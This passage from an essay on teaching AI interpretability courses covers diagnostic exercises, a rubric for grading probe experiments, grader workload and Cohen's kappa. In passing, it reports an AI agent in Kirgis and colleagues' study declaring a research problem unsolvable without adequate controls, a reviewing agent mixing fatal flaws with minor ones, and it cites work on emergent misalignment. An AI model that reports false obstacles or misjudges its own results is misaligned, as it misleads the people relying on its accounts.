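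An exercise on a failure the instructor has diagnosed takes much less work to run than an open extension. Students can get a hint when they are stuck and compare their explanation with the answer afterwards. But they know from the start that something is wrong, whereas a researcher often has to notice this first. An instructor could include two steering results, one sound and one flawed, and ask students which to believe and why. A computer could mark the choice, and a teaching assistant could read the reasons.

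I would set this exercise before the extension, because students who have diagnosed one failure will probably find it easier to plan for their own.

 

### Grading work that has no answer key

Rinberg wanted Harvard's assignments to be hard to do and easy to verify, and he thinks recreating a paper's main figure meets this standard fairly well. A grader can compare two graphs in a minute, while the students have to get a whole experiment working. Harvard also required a meaningful change to the experiment, partly so that students couldn't simply run Claude Code on the published code. Rinberg acknowledged that better AI tools might eventually make even this too easy. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research projects, so a matching figure may already be weak evidence of a student's ability.

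Harvard's staff judged the more open projects on their rationale, evaluation design and literature review. None of these depends on a positive result, but a grader can't check them by comparing graphs.

In Stanford's CS 221M, the final project counts for 75% of the grade and participation for the rest. According to the *CS 221M Final Project Description*, staff grade the project on completing the replication and on readability. If a group adds its own research, staff grade that part only on clarity, so other students should be able to understand its goal and the results so far.

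This protects students who try something ambitious and don't finish. However, a clear report on a probe that detects sentence length would meet the same standard, even if the group believed the probe detected truth. Stanford's mentors and the instructors who ask questions at the poster session may notice the mistake, but the published criteria don't require them to take marks off for it.

A rubric for the probe extension could keep Stanford's indifference to the result and add marks for the quality of the evidence:

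| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Missing, or written after the results | Gives an expected result | Also gives a result that would count against the idea |
| Data | Both explanations predict the same result | Separates them for some sentences | Separates them for most sentences |
| Controls | None | Shows that the method can detect a real effect | Also tests a specific alternative explanation |
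| Code | The grader can't run it | Runs, but gives a different main result | Reproduces the main result |
| Conclusion | Claims more than the results support | Fits the results | Also explains what remains uncertain |

Students get no points for predicting correctly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment, so a beginner's wrong prediction isn't a sign of poor work. Giving points for correct predictions would also encourage students to choose questions with obvious answers.

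Suppose one student tests the probe on new sentences about cities, gets 97% accuracy and concludes that the model has a sense of truth. The code works and the student wrote down an expected result, but the data can't separate truth from likelihood and there are no controls. This work earns three points out of ten. Another student predicts 80% on negated sentences and gets 38%. The same probe still gets 95% on ordinary sentences it hasn't seen, and a new probe trained on half the negated sentences gets 90% on the other half. The layer evidently contains the information, but the original probe doesn't pick it up. If the student concludes this and admits that the probe might be tracking likelihood or ignoring "not", the work can earn all ten points.

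The second student's extra checks make the negative result useful. Under this rubric, the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study that declared its problem unsolvable would lose points for both its controls and its conclusion.

### Staff time and agreement between graders

If a grader needs 15 minutes for each short report, grading 23 groups, as in Harvard's course, takes almost six hours, or twice that if two people read each report. Individual reports from 65 students would take one grader about 16 hours. Staff can reduce this time by running automated tests on the probe function first and reading only the reports based on working code.

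There is some evidence that students benefit from the extra attention. In *Effects of Human vs. Automatic Feedback on Students' Understanding of AI Concepts* (2020), students who received human feedback got better course grades overall than those who received automatic feedback, and the difference was largest in the middle half of each group. The researchers suggest that human feedback helped by explaining how the details of the code related to its logic. The assignments were in programming, so the result may not apply to comments on experimental design.

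Classmates can do some of the reading. arena-in-12-weeks suggests that, for each result, the group appoint a skeptic who has to name a possible confound before the group celebrates. At Stanford, groups give each other feedback in the seventh week, when they should have code that recreates a figure. Harvard's students shared one-page proposals, but most didn't seem to read each other's, and Rinberg suggested requiring everyone to comment on one or two. Comments are most useful at the proposal stage, because students can still add a missing control.

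A language model could also check for missing controls, but it shouldn't set the grade, because the reviewing agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study mixed fatal problems with minor ones.

Graders will disagree more about a conclusion than about whether a function returns 34. To measure this, two of them can mark the same reports independently and calculate Cohen's kappa,

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the share of reports on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they decide whether each of 20 reports has an adequate control, and they agree on 16. If each grader approves half the reports, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.6. If each approves 18 of the 20, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa is about −0.1. In that case each grader rejected two reports, but they never rejected the same one.

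Neither Harvard nor Stanford seems to have published figures of this kind. A course could start by having all its graders mark the same five reports from a previous year and discuss every difference of more than one point. If they can't agree on what counts as an adequate control, they should rewrite that row of the rubric before students see it.
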